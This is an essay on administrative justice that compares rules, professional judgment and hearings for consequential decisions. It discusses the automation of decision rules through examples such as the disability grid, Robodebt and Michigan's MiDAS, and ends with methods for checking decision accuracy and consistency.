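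Most of these rules also impose the same requirements on every decision above a single threshold, whereas under the cost test the burden rises with the harm. Colorado sets no minimum amount for lending, so a scoring program that refuses someone a $500 credit line triggers the same notice and the same thirty-day explanation as one that denies someone a job. Canada's directive comes closest to the logic of *Eldridge* because its requirements depend on how severe the effects are and how easily someone could reverse them. As first issued, it let software decide alone at the two lower impact levels and required a human to make the final decision at the two higher ones.

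## Choosing between rules, professional judgment and a hearing

A designer who knows how much to spend on each decision must still choose what to spend it on. Two hundred dollars a case might buy a clerk's check of the records, some time with a specialist or a short hearing. Which of these prevents the most errors depends on what people tend to get wrong. In some decisions, nobody can define an error until someone has decided what the person deserves.

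### Four questions

Each of Mashaw's three models justifies decisions differently, and each justification holds only under certain conditions. Four questions test whether those conditions are met.

The case for rules is strong when someone with authority has already settled the criteria, because rules are inexpensive to apply, easy to check and hard to bend for a friend. Kagan gives tax collection as an example, and adds that visible rules help an agency justify itself to the people it has to refuse. But a planning agency that can exempt a building from zoning rules has to judge whether the benefit to the community outweighs the harm to the neighbours, which Kagan considers an essentially political judgment. A formula would only shift that judgment to whoever wrote it. One practical check is to give several experienced deciders the same files, tell them what facts to assume, and see how often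 they agree.

The choice depends partly on whether staff can record the deciding facts in standard form. Income, dates of employment and missed payments fit on a form, but pain and a manager's tone of voice do not. A designer can take a sample of old cases, identify the fact that decided each one, and count how many of those facts have a box on the form. If many have none, the process needs someone trained to look for them. Kagan cites Christopher Jewell's study of welfare offices, in which professionally trained caseworkers in Malmö, Sweden, consulted one another and adapted their decisions to the client, while American caseworkers with much less training kept to the regulations. An employer that gives untrained supervisors wide discretion, even if it calls this professional judgment, is likely to get inconsistent decisions made without expertise.

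The right process depends partly on whether the decision is about blame or desert. Suppose a factory dismisses two workers, one because it is closing her production line and the other because it believes he stole some tools. Even if both lose the same wages, they need different processes. The woman needs the factory to have an accurate list of who works on the line. The man needs a hearing, because he is accused of theft and may know something that no record contains, such as that the foreman let him borrow the tools.

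Professional treatment depends on the decider and the person continuing to deal with each other. A doctor who misjudges a patient can change the treatment later, but an employer that misjudges an applicant usually never sees her again.

The two sides may disagree about whether they have a relationship. Halliday, Meers and Tomlinson, in *Procedural Legitimacy Logics within the Digital Welfare State* (2024), interviewed 12 senior officials, 19 welfare advisers and 19 claimants about Universal Credit, a British benefit that most people claim and manage online. The officials saw it as a service that should be easy to use, and the advisers saw it as a legal entitlement. The claimants tended to see a relationship with the state, and they wanted the state to treat them with respect.

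Tomlinson, Cichocka and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Bureaucratic Justice in Universal Credit* with a survey of 1,514 current and recent claimants. They use "bureaucratic justice" to mean how fair and legitimate claimants believe the system is. The best predictor was whether claimants felt that officials listened to them and considered their situation. After allowing for the other four qualities in the survey, a one-point rise on that measure went with a 0.37-point rise in perceived justice, compared with 0.18 for neutral, consistent rules. Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire, which had ten questions on individual treatment and only two on neutrality, as the researchers acknowledge. People who like the system may also rate everything about it favourably. Still, the results suggest that consistency alone may not satisfy the people affected by decisions.

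The four answers often conflict. A dismissal for persistent lateness involves a written rule and clock records, but also an excuse that may or may not be good. Unless its handbook makes dismissal automatic, the employer can divide the decision, as the Supreme Court did in *Campbell*. It can use the records to establish how often the worker was late and a hearing to establish whether he was to blame.

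### How a wrong choice shows itself

William Simon, a law professor at Stanford, represented welfare recipients in Boston from 1979 to 1981. One of his clients lost her payments because she could not produce a recent letter confirming that one of her four children was enrolled at school. It was August, and the school office was closed. She had supplied letters for all four children three times in the previous six months. When the office reopened, she took the letter to her caseworker, who told her, "There is nothing I can do." The caseworker meant that nobody in her own unit could help. The mother could have got her payments back at once by filing a new application with a different unit, but nobody told her this until the cheques had stopped.

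Simon's *Legality, Bureaucracy, and Class in the Welfare System* (1983) describes how Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the largest American cash assistance programme, had changed since the 1960s. Officials turned general standards into rules, tightened control from above and filled front-line jobs with less educated, less skilled staff. The programme had once exempted a family's car if the family "needed" it, but now exempted it if it was worth less than $1,500. States that had paid extra for a diabetic's diet or a baby's crib moved towards a single allowance based only on family size. Massachusetts listed thirty documents it might demand, and a typical applicant had to produce about half of them, which meant dealing with five or six other bureaucracies.

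Simon also shows how a rule can defeat its own purpose. To estimate monthly income, the worker added up the three latest weekly pay stubs, divided by three and multiplied by 4.3, the number of weeks in a month. For a woman who earns $100 a week but works only three weeks a month, the formula gives $430 instead of $300, so her family receives too little. In the actual case behind this example, the worker knew the result was wrong but believed his handbook required it.

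A defender of Mashaw could reply that this was not bureaucratic rationality, since Mashaw expected an agency to find the facts itself and get them right. That is a fair answer to the pay stubs and the school letter, but it doesn't address Simon's point about measurement. Federal reviewers found errors in 41 per cent of the programme's cases in 1973 and 25 per cent in 1976. Simon cites an estimate that about a third of this improvement came from replacing standards with simpler rules. A reviewer has much less room to disagree with a caseworker about whether a family's car is worth $1,500 than about whether the family needs it. An agency can therefore lower its error rate by asking an easier question, without getting any better at finding families in need.

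Simon preferred looser standards, local control and better-educated staff. He admitted that his argument for them was "speculative and inconclusive", and his evidence came largely from one programme and his own practice. The system before the reforms had serious faults too. Welfare workers had disqualified families because of the mother's sexual conduct and forced their way into homes at night to look for a man. When professional judgment is the wrong choice, or has no professional ethic behind it, the signs are intrusion, moralising and results that depend on which official a person gets.

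Hearings can also fail in a less obvious way, by drawing attention away from substance and towards procedure. Kagan describes an American law under which parents of disabled children meet school staff every year to agree on a plan for the child's education. Dissatisfied parents can appeal to a review panel and eventually to a court. The yearly meetings often became formal and adversarial in anticipation of those appeals. Two researchers whom Kagan quotes found that attention to notices, signatures and deadlines offered "an easy substitute for harder substantive questions".

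Kagan sorts these failures by whether officials care about the rules, the purpose behind them, both or neither. Officials who care only about the rules are legalistic, like the worker with the pay stubs. Those who care only about the purpose make exceptions case by case. Those who care about both look for a principled exception they can apply again, which Kagan calls legal creativity. Officials who have given up on both let backlogs grow, keep demanding more proof or process files as an empty ritual, which he calls retreatism. A manager who sees retreatism should look at staffing and caseload before changing the model, because Kagan finds it most likely in agencies badly short of staff and resources.

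Kagan argues that agencies often choose a model because of mistrust rather than fit. Politicians who distrust officials' discretion impose rules, and people who find an agency too rigid demand hearings and lawyers. These pressures can also reinforce each other. By his account, welfare lawyers won hearings for their clients in the 1960s, conservative politicians responded with more detailed rules and audits to control spending, and agencies replaced social workers with clerks. Much of what Simon disliked was thus partly a reaction to the hearings those earlier lawyers had won.

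### Whether three models are enough

Michael Adler, a socio-legal scholar at the University of Edinburgh, thought that Mashaw's scheme had missed the changes in public management since 1983. In 2003 he added three models:

- Under managerialism, managers have freedom to run their departments but must meet performance targets. The remedy for failure is publicity.
- Consumerism aims at satisfied users, often through a published charter of service standards. Users can complain or claim compensation.
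- In a market, providers compete for customers, who can leave for a rival or sue.

Adler also matched remedies to Mashaw's own models. He paired bureaucratic rationality with internal review, professional treatment with a second opinion or a complaint to a professional body, and moral judgment with an appeal to a court or tribunal. This may be the most useful part of his scheme for a designer, because it shows when a remedy doesn't suit the kind of decision being challenged. For example, an internal review that only confirms a surgeon filled in the form correctly does little for a patient who doubts the surgeon's judgment.

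Critics accept that Adler described real pressures but doubt that he found three new ways of deciding a case. Halliday and Scott point out that a hospital can survey its patients' satisfaction while its doctors still decide by medical expertise. The legal scholar Paul Daly defends the original three models on his blog, Administrative Law Matters, arguing that managerialism and consumerism mostly affect how an organisation supervises its staff and handles complaints. He makes an exception for markets, which can replace the official's decision altogether. Arvind and colleagues also find only one new model for front-line decisions, in which the decision-maker asks what the person wants and the two reach a settlement.

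Kagan's grid shows much the same gap in a different way. It sorts processes by who controls them and how tightly written rules bind them. The table includes Halliday and Scott's matches between the grid and Mashaw's models.

| | Informal: few binding rules | Formal: detailed rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical: an official controls the process | Expert or political judgment (professional treatment) | Bureaucratic legalism (bureaucratic rationality) |
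| Participatory: the people affected can argue and influence the result | Negotiation or mediation (no match) | Adversarial legalism (moral judgment) |

Halliday and Scott conclude that Mashaw's set of models was lopsided. The missing model is negotiation, which Mashaw himself included among his ideal kinds of process in 1985. Leaving it out of the disability book made sense, since a claimant can't negotiate a partial finding of disability with the Social Security Administration. But a borrower who has fallen behind can negotiate a repayment plan, and an employee can negotiate the terms on which she leaves. Someone designing for private firms therefore needs negotiation as a fourth option. She should use it cautiously where one side has far less power, because consent means little when a person can't realistically refuse.

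Halliday and Scott wanted a scheme that would cover every possible conception of administrative justice. They borrowed two dimensions from the anthropologist Mary Douglas: how strongly people belong to a group, and how tightly outside rules govern their lives. These combine to give four outlooks. Hierarchists belong strongly to a group, live under tight rules, and respect expertise and authority. Individualists have weak ties and few rules, and prefer to make their own bargains. Egalitarians belong strongly to a group but have few outside rules, and want its members to decide as equals. Fatalists live under tight rules without feeling that they belong, and think luck decides what happens to them whatever they do.

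The scheme is good at explaining why people react differently to the same process. For example, a fatalist who qualifies for a benefit might not bother to appeal, so a low appeal rate does not show that claimants are content. The scheme is much less helpful for choosing a process. Arvind and colleagues' version puts bureaucratic rationality, professional treatment and managerialism in the same quarter, so it can't help a designer decide whether to hire a clerk or a doctor.

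Margaret Doyle and Nick O'Brien also object that Mashaw's models focus too much on how an official handles an individual case, and they want a more democratic approach built on equality. Daly replies in *In Defence of Mashaw's Administrative Justice Models* (2019) that Mashaw was interpreting the existing system, and that reformers need some framework to start from. He also observes that people sometimes expect professional treatment or moral judgment from officials who are neither professionals nor judges. People probably expect the same of human resources managers. Daly's defence works for front-line decisions, provided that the designer adds negotiation.

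### What computers do to the balance

Adler and Henman (2005), in *Computerisation and E-Government in Social Security*, asked experts how computers had affected the six models. In mid-2000 they sent questionnaires about social security in 13 wealthy OECD countries to 23 experts, some inside government and some independent. They picked two indicators for each model. The indicators of bureaucratic rationality, for instance, were well-defined eligibility rules and internal review, while those of professional treatment were official discretion and the availability of a second opinion. The experts rated each indicator's importance on a five-point scale, and then rated whether computers had made it more or less important.

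Bureaucratic rationality was strong in every country. *Justice Beyond the Courts*, a later chapter on the same research, ranks managerialism and legality (Adler and Henman's name for moral judgment) next in importance. Markets, professional treatment and consumerism came last. Computers had strengthened rules and performance targets, weakened professional treatment more than any other model, and barely affected appeals. Denmark and the Netherlands were exceptions where discretion had grown, possibly because computers there gave staff better information instead of deciding for them. No country's experts agreed that claimants had helped design the systems.

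Adler and Henman attached a "health warning" to their findings, because most countries had only two informants and some had one. Sweden's score of 63 per cent for professional treatment, the highest of any country, is therefore one or two people's opinion. Discretion is also a poor measure of professionalism, because a fall in discretion could mean that computers displaced either expertise or whim. The direction of the change is still plausible. Daly argues in *Artificial Administration* that a program determines in advance what actions are possible, which leaves less room for human judgment.

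Fieldwork shows that judgment may move somewhere less visible rather than disappear. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) spent two years studying a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin and interviewed 20 of its staff. Caseworkers had to complete a 104-item assessment of each foster child. Its designers had meant it to help people discuss a child's needs and plan care, but the agency's software used the answers to recommend mental health services, choose one of five levels of foster home, and set the payment to the foster parents.

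Staff responded by changing the answers. One consultant described a child who became severely ill every holiday season, so that a foster parent had to stop work to care for the child full-time. The assessment covered only the previous thirty days, so the team edited the scores before the holidays came. Other caseworkers exaggerated a child's needs so that the foster parents would get enough money to keep the child. A therapist also objected to the scores, saying that children's behaviour often gets worse at the start of successful therapy. The caseworkers may well have been right about what each child needed, but they exercised their professional judgment by falsifying the record. Supervisors could not review their reasons, and anyone who later relied on the data would be misled.

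Saxena and Guha also describe a simpler tool that helped caseworkers organise their own thinking about a child's trauma. They report that it led to better outcomes, but only after the agency had invested heavily in making it work. Their evidence comes from staff at a single agency, but like the Danish and Dutch exceptions, it suggests that software that informs a professional does less damage to professional treatment than software that replaces her conclusion.

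Letting a human override the software brings its own inconsistency. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, 2026) models discretion as a limited budget. An official who overrides a recommendation today has less room to do so later, so she should save her overrides for the cases where they help most. In Pokharel's data, overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. Unless the cases also differ by day, a person's chance of an exception depends partly on the day her file arrives. An organisation that relies on overrides should at least record when they happen.

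The claim that computers promote bureaucratic rationality is also harder to apply to newer software. The programs in Adler and Henman's survey mostly applied rules that people had written. Bell (2021) argues that artificial intelligence could curb inconsistent decisions by low-level officials, but that its opaqueness and unintuitive correlations threaten the principle of judging people individually by announced criteria. A program that derives its criteria from past data can be perfectly consistent and still fail Mashaw's test, because nobody with authority chose the criteria and the person being judged can't learn what they were.

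Language models weaken a different constraint, since they can read narratives that would have had to be entered on a form for older software. The question about standard forms is therefore less decisive than it was in 1983. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) builds on research that applied text analysis to social workers' case notes. The question about criteria remains, because someone still has to decide how much weight a sympathetic story should carry.

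*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that justice requires accountability, and that only those who respond to reward and punishment can take part in a system that assigns responsibility. On that view, an employer that uses software to decide whether a worker is to blame for misconduct must still name a person who will answer for the judgment. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* goes further and would keep every decision that involves fairness, equity or rights under human control, with AI in a supporting role. That test is too broad to sort consequential decisions, since nearly all of them involve fairness. Whether a decision blames someone is a narrower and more workable test.

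### A provisional assignment

Applied by analogy to courts and private firms, the four questions suggest these starting points:

- Courts should use moral judgment wherever a decision turns on guilt, blame or desert, with rules to limit how far one judge departs from another.
- Employers should use bureaucratic rationality to screen applicants against criteria they can tie to the job, and trained professional judgment for qualities that no form can record.
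- Firing calls for moral judgment when the employer alleges fault, and for bureaucratic rationality when it is cutting jobs for its own reasons.
- Lenders should use bureaucratic rationality to grant or refuse credit, because most of the relevant facts fit a standard form and the lender has no need to judge what the borrower deserves.

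## Turning rules into software

Organisations that decide by rules usually want a computer to apply them. The Social Security Administration did much the same on paper in 1978, when it adopted the grid, a set of tables that determines whether a disabled person could do other work. Officials, judges and claimants have had more than forty years to learn the grid's strengths and faults, and many of those faults recur in software.

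### The grid as a program on paper

Before 1978, a vocational expert usually testified about whether any jobs existed that a claimant could do. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler, Secretary of Health and Human Services v. Campbell* (1983), the ruling that upheld the grid, the justices noted that critics often accused these experts of treating similar claimants inconsistently. The grid replaced the testimony with a look-up based on physical ability, age, education and work experience. These are the results for an unskilled worker who can read but did not finish high school, from the Social Security Administration's *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404*, which is the grid's current text:

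| Age | Can do only sedentary work | Can do light work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–44 | Not disabled | Not disabled |
| 45–49 | Not disabled | Not disabled |
| 50–54 | Disabled | Not disabled |
| 55 and over | Disabled | Disabled |

The answers depend partly on how many jobs remain open to the person. The agency counted about 200 unskilled sedentary occupations and about 1,600 when it included light ones. It also judged that people find it harder to adapt to new work as they get older.

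The grid made decisions more uniform, because deciders who make the same four findings must reach the same result. It also meant that the agency didn't have to prove at each of more than a quarter of a million hearings a year that light jobs exist. Because the agency adopted the tables through public rulemaking, people could dispute the job counts before the tables took effect. The Court thought that claimants did not each need another opportunity to do so.

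But the table cannot correct a wrong finding. Carmen Campbell was a 52-year-old hotel maid with a bad back, and her claim depended on whether she could do light work, which involves lifting up to 20 pounds at times and 10 pounds often. One doctor wrote, without explanation, that she could return to "light-duty work", and another that she could lift only up to 10 pounds. She told the hearing judge several times that she could not lift things, but he never asked how much she could manage, and nobody told her that her claim depended on this. He also did not explore the severe emotional problems for which she later received benefits. Justice Brennan agreed that the table was lawful but criticised the hearing.

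The agency expected that some cases would not fit the grid. A rule applies only if every finding matches it; otherwise the decider must consider all the facts. Under the regulations, hearing judges also should not apply the age limits mechanically to someone on the borderline. Many exceptions involve limits other than strength, such as mental illness, poor eyesight or an intolerance of dust. *Overcoming Gridlock* argues that the agency handled these exceptions so loosely that it lost much of the consistency it had wanted, and that courts disagreed about how to use the grid in such cases. Someone who automates a rule should therefore design the exceptions as carefully as the rule, starting with a way to send a case to a person when no rule fits.

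The facts behind a table also go out of date. According to Nextgov's *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* (2025), the agency still compares claims with job data that the Labor Department developed in 1938 and last updated in 1991. The agency has worked on a replacement since 2012, but in November 2025 it dropped the overhaul that would have introduced one. Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) confirms that the agency left the overhaul out of its plans the following July. Advocates for claimants had strongly opposed the overhaul because press reports said it would also make it harder for older workers to qualify. Still, 35-year-old data make it harder to tell a claimant that the agency has already settled which jobs exist.

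### Three kinds of automation

People wrote the grid's rules by hand. Software can also get its rules from past decisions or from data about what happened to people, and each source has a typical fault. The table follows the classification in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* and includes a suggested test for each fault.

| | Coding written rules | Copying past decisions | Learning rules from outcomes |
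| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the rule comes from | A policy that people wrote | Examples of what human deciders did | Data on an outcome someone wants to predict |
| Example | Checking eligibility for a benefit | Grading essays as teachers would | Predicting which patients need extra care |
| Typical fault | The code departs from the policy, or has no place for an unusual fact | The program repeats human bias, or agrees with people for the wrong reasons | The predicted outcome differs from the real goal |
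| How to look for it | Work out test cases by hand from the policy, including odd ones | Invent cases that separate the right reason from its stand-in | Measure the real goal for people with the same score |

Programmers can make mistakes when they code written rules. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over twenty years because of flawed software. A program can also follow its instructions and still produce an absurd result. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes how Arkansas replaced nurses' judgments about disabled people's home care with an algorithm in 2016. When an assessor answered that an amputee had no foot problems because he had no foot, the program reduced his care. A nurse would have understood that the question was meant to gauge how much help he needed.

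Hand-worked test cases can catch such faults if someone other than the programmer prepares them. It also helps to trace every line of code that affects a decision back to a sentence in the policy, because a line with no such source is a new rule made by the programmer.

Software that copies past decisions is attractive when experts cannot explain how they decide, and it can smooth out differences between graders. But a program that rewards sophisticated vocabulary may agree with teachers about most essays, since good writers tend to know more words, and still give a high mark to well-worded nonsense. Testing the program on a few nonsense essays would reveal this flaw, which a high rate of agreement would not. It also helps to have a second group of experts judge a sample of the old decisions, since bad decisions are not worth copying.

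Learning rules from outcomes avoids relying on the habits of human decision-makers, but someone still has to choose which outcome to predict. One American health system used software to select patients for a programme of extra care. The developers had it predict each patient's medical costs, apparently as a measure of need. Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they received less care, so the software underestimated how much Black patients would benefit from the programme. Comparing the health of patients with the same score can expose this fault. It cannot show whether the developers chose the wrong measure by accident, because the health system may have wanted to save money. If so, predicting costs served that goal, and the objection is to the goal itself.

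The harm from a prediction also depends on how the organisation uses it. *Automated States* (2023), part of a book edited by Zofia Bednarz and Monika Zalnieriute, discusses software that predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time. A study found that a Flemish tool was 2.6 times more likely to wrongly label jobseekers as high-risk if they were born abroad. That mistake may do little damage if the label gives them access to voluntary training, but it is much more serious if they must join a punitive work scheme or lose their benefits.

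### Stating the goal in advance

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote the textbook behind this classification, now thinks that research on fair algorithms covers too little of the system. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks instead how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the whole organisations that make decisions, including their software, staff and dealings with the people they judge.

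Software changes how such an organisation sets its goals. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials usually compare a few concrete policies and settle on one they can all accept, even if they do not agree on what it is for. Often they find out how much they value one aim against another only by making the choice. Lindblom called this "muddling through" and defended it. Technologists often imagine instead that officials first agree on their goals and then choose the policy that best achieves them.

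Developers of a program that learns from data must tell it what to predict or maximise, so they cannot leave their priorities unstated. Even a simple scoring formula requires explicit weights. Suppose a housing authority has one flat to offer and two families who want it. One spends 60 per cent of its income on rent, while the other spends 35 per cent and includes a veteran. A committee can choose the veteran's family without saying how much military service should count. A formula that adds a veteran's bonus to the rent percentage will rank that family first only if someone sets the bonus above 25 points.

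This can be an advantage. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites a study of real housing authorities by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that the authorities put veterans ahead of families especially burdened by rent and rarely explained why. A published bonus of 26 points would at least give critics a specific number to challenge.

Narayanan worries about who will choose the number. Officials have no principled method for setting it, so the most persistent party may get its way. Or officials may leave the choice to programmers, who have no authority to make it and may pick whatever is easiest to compute. He argues that this has already happened with organ transplants, where allocation algorithms have favoured aims such as saving the most lives over considerations such as what patients deserve, apparently without much public debate.

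As a remedy, he suggests setting goals while building the model. Officials would look at who gains and who loses under one version, change the goals if they dislike the result, and try again. This keeps some of Lindblom's method, and it could work well if the officials publish their final goals. Otherwise, outsiders could not check that someone with authority had chosen the goals.

The problem is less severe when programmers turn written rules into code. They can put the grid into software without knowing why 50 is the crucial age, because the agency has already made that choice. They run into trouble where the rules are vague and they have to choose a meaning.

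Human officials can also rethink a rule when they meet an unexpected case, whereas a conventional program applies its existing rule. Narayanan wrote in August 2025 that software was not close to being able to adapt a policy to a new situation or recognise when a person should take over. Language models have improved quickly since then, so this technical limit may not last. But an agency would still have to decide whether it wanted software to reinterpret its rules.

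### When code becomes policy

Legal scholars began applying Mashaw's standard to government computers before most of these techniques existed. *Data Processing and Government Administration* (Schwartz, 1992) examined Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the welfare programme that Simon had criticised, and Child Support Enforcement, which collected money from absent parents. Agencies used computers to centralise control over such programmes, which encouraged them to gather more personal information and share it with more officials.

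Schwartz judged these systems by their effects on bureaucratic justice and on human autonomy. Using both standards makes sense because they can conflict. An agency can often decide more accurately if it knows more about someone's life, so an agency concerned only with accuracy has little reason to stop collecting personal information. Schwartz recommended transparent systems, limited rights for the people whose data the government held, and independent government monitoring.

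By 2008, software was making many decisions itself. Citron's *Technological Due Process*, published that year, argued that this undermined a bargain in American administrative law. An agency generally owes a person notice and a hearing when it decides her case, and it usually has to publish a draft and consider comments when it makes a rule for everyone. *Campbell* depended on that bargain, because claimants lost the chance to argue about which jobs exist only because the agency had already settled the question in public. Citron found that programmers routinely change the substance of a rule when they translate it into code. The result is new policy that the public never sees, and people who lose under it may not learn enough to challenge it.

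One of her examples is Colorado's benefits system, which, according to Calo and Citron, decided cases using more than 900 rules that had never gone through public rulemaking. It ended Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, for breast cancer patients by applying financial limits that no law authorised. It refused food stamps to people with past drug convictions, in violation of Colorado law. It also required eligibility workers to ask applicants whether they were "beggars".

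Software can also influence policy before anyone writes the code. Citron reports that technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been hard and expensive to automate. This adds to the pressure that Simon saw on welfare agencies to ask easier questions.

Citron also saw that the cost test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* works badly for software when a court applies it to one claimant at a time. Suppose an expert charges $100,000 to take a program apart, and a fault in it has cost each of 1,000 people $2,000. No single claimant's loss justifies hiring the expert, but together they have lost $2 million, twenty times the expert's fee. A court should compare the fixed cost of examining the code with the total harm to everyone it affects. Citron therefore wanted agencies to look for faults themselves, through structured quality control, instead of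 relying on claimants to prove them.

In 2020, Calo and Citron asked the more basic question of why such agencies should have power at all. The usual answer in American law is that legislatures lack the expertise and flexibility for a complicated world, so they delegate to agencies that have both. But Arkansas officials admitted in court that they did not know how their home-care algorithm worked, and the people who created and sold it could not or would not explain it either. Calo and Citron ask why a legislature that likes automation wouldn't hire the software company itself if an agency gives up its expertise and discretion.

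Calo and Citron's argument is strong against agencies that buy software they do not understand. It is much weaker against something like the grid, which the agency's own staff wrote, published and could explain line by line. Their evidence comes mainly from lawsuits, which document how badly some systems failed but are a poor guide to how often systems fail. They recommend that agencies keep using technology but choose tools that add to their expertise. In Mashaw's terms, Arkansas replaced professional treatment without achieving bureaucratic rationality, because officials who cannot explain a program can hardly show that it applies the rules correctly.

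### Robodebt

Australia pays benefits fortnightly, and recipients report their earnings for each fortnight. Centrelink, the government's benefits service, had long compared these reports with the annual incomes on record at the tax office. When the two did not match, staff would phone the employer to find out what the person had earned each fortnight. *Artificial Administration in Action*, a 2019 blog post by Daly, describes what happened when the government automated this process under a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

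Centrelink now sent people to a website to explain the mismatch themselves, in some cases with evidence going back to 2010. If they could not, the software divided their annual income equally across 26 fortnights. It treated any difference between this average and the income they had reported as undeclared income and automatically produced a debt notice.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing. Averaging the $26,000 on her tax record over the year assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she had no job. The software therefore calculates $13,000 of undeclared income, although the correct figure is zero. Her supposed debt is the benefit she would have lost on that income. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight (an invented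 rule), she would appear to owe $425 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,525.

Now suppose a man earns the same wages in the same 13 fortnights, but claims benefits while he is working and hides his pay. Averaging again assigns $1,000 to each fortnight, so he appears to have hidden $13,000 when he actually hid $26,000. The formula gives the same $13,000 for the woman, who hid nothing.

More generally, if someone earns *w* in each of *k* fortnights and truthfully reports nothing while claiming benefits in the rest, averaging invents undeclared income of

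(26 − *k*) × *kw* ÷ 26

This is zero only if she worked in every fortnight or in none, so the method was bound to fail for casual and seasonal workers who claimed benefits between jobs. Centrelink had not modelled in advance how many debts the system would overstate. Many people nevertheless accepted the averaged figure, perhaps because they trusted it or no longer had the payslips to disprove it. The number of cases that Centrelink generated for possible enforcement rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week.

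The calculations were also unlawful. *Automated States* calls Robodebt an A$1.8 billion catastrophe. It says court review and class actions finally stopped the scheme, after appeals to outside tribunals had corrected only 0.05 per cent of the errors. Justice Murphy, who approved the class action settlement, called the scheme a "shameful chapter" and a "massive failure of public administration". He said its failings should have been obvious to the senior public servants in charge and, at different points, to the responsible minister. The royal commissioner who investigated the scheme reached a similar conclusion in July 2023.

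Daly reads the scandal as bureaucratic rationality displacing professional treatment. A human official could notice that someone was struggling to read the letters or was close to a crisis, and could explain what to do next. Centrelink did not pursue people it had already flagged as vulnerable, but the software could not identify others who were nearly as vulnerable. It also kept collecting debts in the weeks before Christmas. This displacement fits the pattern Adler and Henman found in their survey.

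This explains the scheme's coldness better than it explains its false debts. Phoning an employer to check someone's pay is the kind of fact-finding that bureaucratic rationality requires. It is not professional treatment in Mashaw's sense, because it needs no special expertise and does not depend on what the recipient needs. Robodebt replaced this fact-finding with a guess and left recipients to disprove it.

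We can test Daly's reading by imagining the same software with accurate pay records for every fortnight. It would not have accused the honest woman of anything. Some people with genuine debts would still have received confusing letters, or demands for money they could not afford to repay, and Daly is right that a human official might have treated them better. But most of the scandal would not have happened, even without a return to professional treatment. Robodebt failed even by the standards of bureaucratic rationality, because it got the facts wrong and used a calculation that the law did not allow. Centrelink had also used automation before, and *Automated States* notes that its earlier computer systems had protected the quality of decisions while the government cut the agency's staff.

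Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), charged more than 40,000 people and billed them for about five times the benefits they had received. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, repeats these figures from another account and adds that 93 per cent of the charges were wrong. If that rate held throughout, an official who checked twenty random charges by hand would have expected to find about nineteen mistakes.

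## Checking that decisions are accurate and consistent

Most faults are harder to spot than Michigan's false fraud charges. From outside, an agency that decides 95 per cent of cases correctly looks much the same as one that decides 85 per cent correctly. To tell the difference, organisations use quality assurance, checking a sample of their own decisions to find and correct errors. How well this works depends on what the reviewers count as an error and how the organisation uses the results.

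### Accuracy, consistency and validity

The warehouse loader's disability claim depended on whether he could still do light work. An examiner's answer can be wrong, or it can differ from another examiner's. Even a correct assessment of his back can be a poor guide to whether he could hold a job.

| | The question in the loader's case | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Can he lift 20 pounds at times and 10 pounds often, as light work requires? | A reviewer re-examines the file and fills any gaps in the evidence |
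| Consistency | Would another examiner with the same file rate him the same way? | Several examiners decide the same files separately |
| Validity | Does being able to lift that much show that he can hold a job? | Researchers follow people after the decision and see who works |

An organisation can pass one of these checks and fail another. Examiners who all follow an outdated list of jobs will agree with each other and apply the rules accurately, but their decisions will be no better than the list. Re-reading the files won't reveal this, because the evidence lies outside them. *Reforming the System of Review by Administrative Law Judges in Disability Insurance* (Warshawsky and Marchand, 2015) cites one useful study of this kind. It found that rejected applicants who were young and had conditions that are rarely fatal showed a relatively strong attachment to the labour force. This gives some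 support for refusing them, but provides little evidence about a 52-year-old loader.

Consistency is the easiest of the three to measure, and measuring it gives a minimum for the error rate even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose two examiners disagree about 20 per cent of the files they both read. If each file has one right answer, at least one examiner is wrong every time they disagree, so their error rates average at least 10 per cent. Agreement is much less informative, since two examiners who agree on everything may be making the same mistakes.

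### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

In fiscal year 1982, hearing judges reversed about 53 per cent of the disability refusals they reviewed. Greenberg, a hearing judge, reports that individual judges' rates ranged from 10 to 90 per cent and that 66 per cent of judges reversed more than half their cases. These figures alone do not show that the state agencies got most of their refusals wrong.

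But a reversal rate covers only the people who appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims, 10 per cent of the claimants appeal, and judges reverse 53 per cent of the refusals they review. The judges overturn 5,300 decisions, and nobody reviews the 90,000 refusals that weren't appealed. Assuming the judges are always right, the same reversal rate is consistent with an agency error rate of 5.3 per cent, if all 90,000 of those refusals were correct, or 23.3 per cent, if a fifth of them were wrong.

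A high reversal rate may also just mean that the cases were close. *Need Like Cases Be Decided Alike?* (Gifford, 1983), a review of Mashaw's book, quotes an earlier study in which Mashaw's team made this point. If only borderline cases reach the judges, and the judges decide them afresh, the expected reversal rate is 50%.

But that can't explain the spread between judges. If each judge decided 240 cases a year by coin toss, nearly all of them would fall between 40 and 60 per cent. Mashaw's team found that much of the overall rate came from differences in how judges approached their cases. Two judges at the extremes who heard similar cases would disagree about at least 80 per cent of them. By the reasoning above, their error rates would average at least 40 per cent, unless many of the cases had no single right answer.

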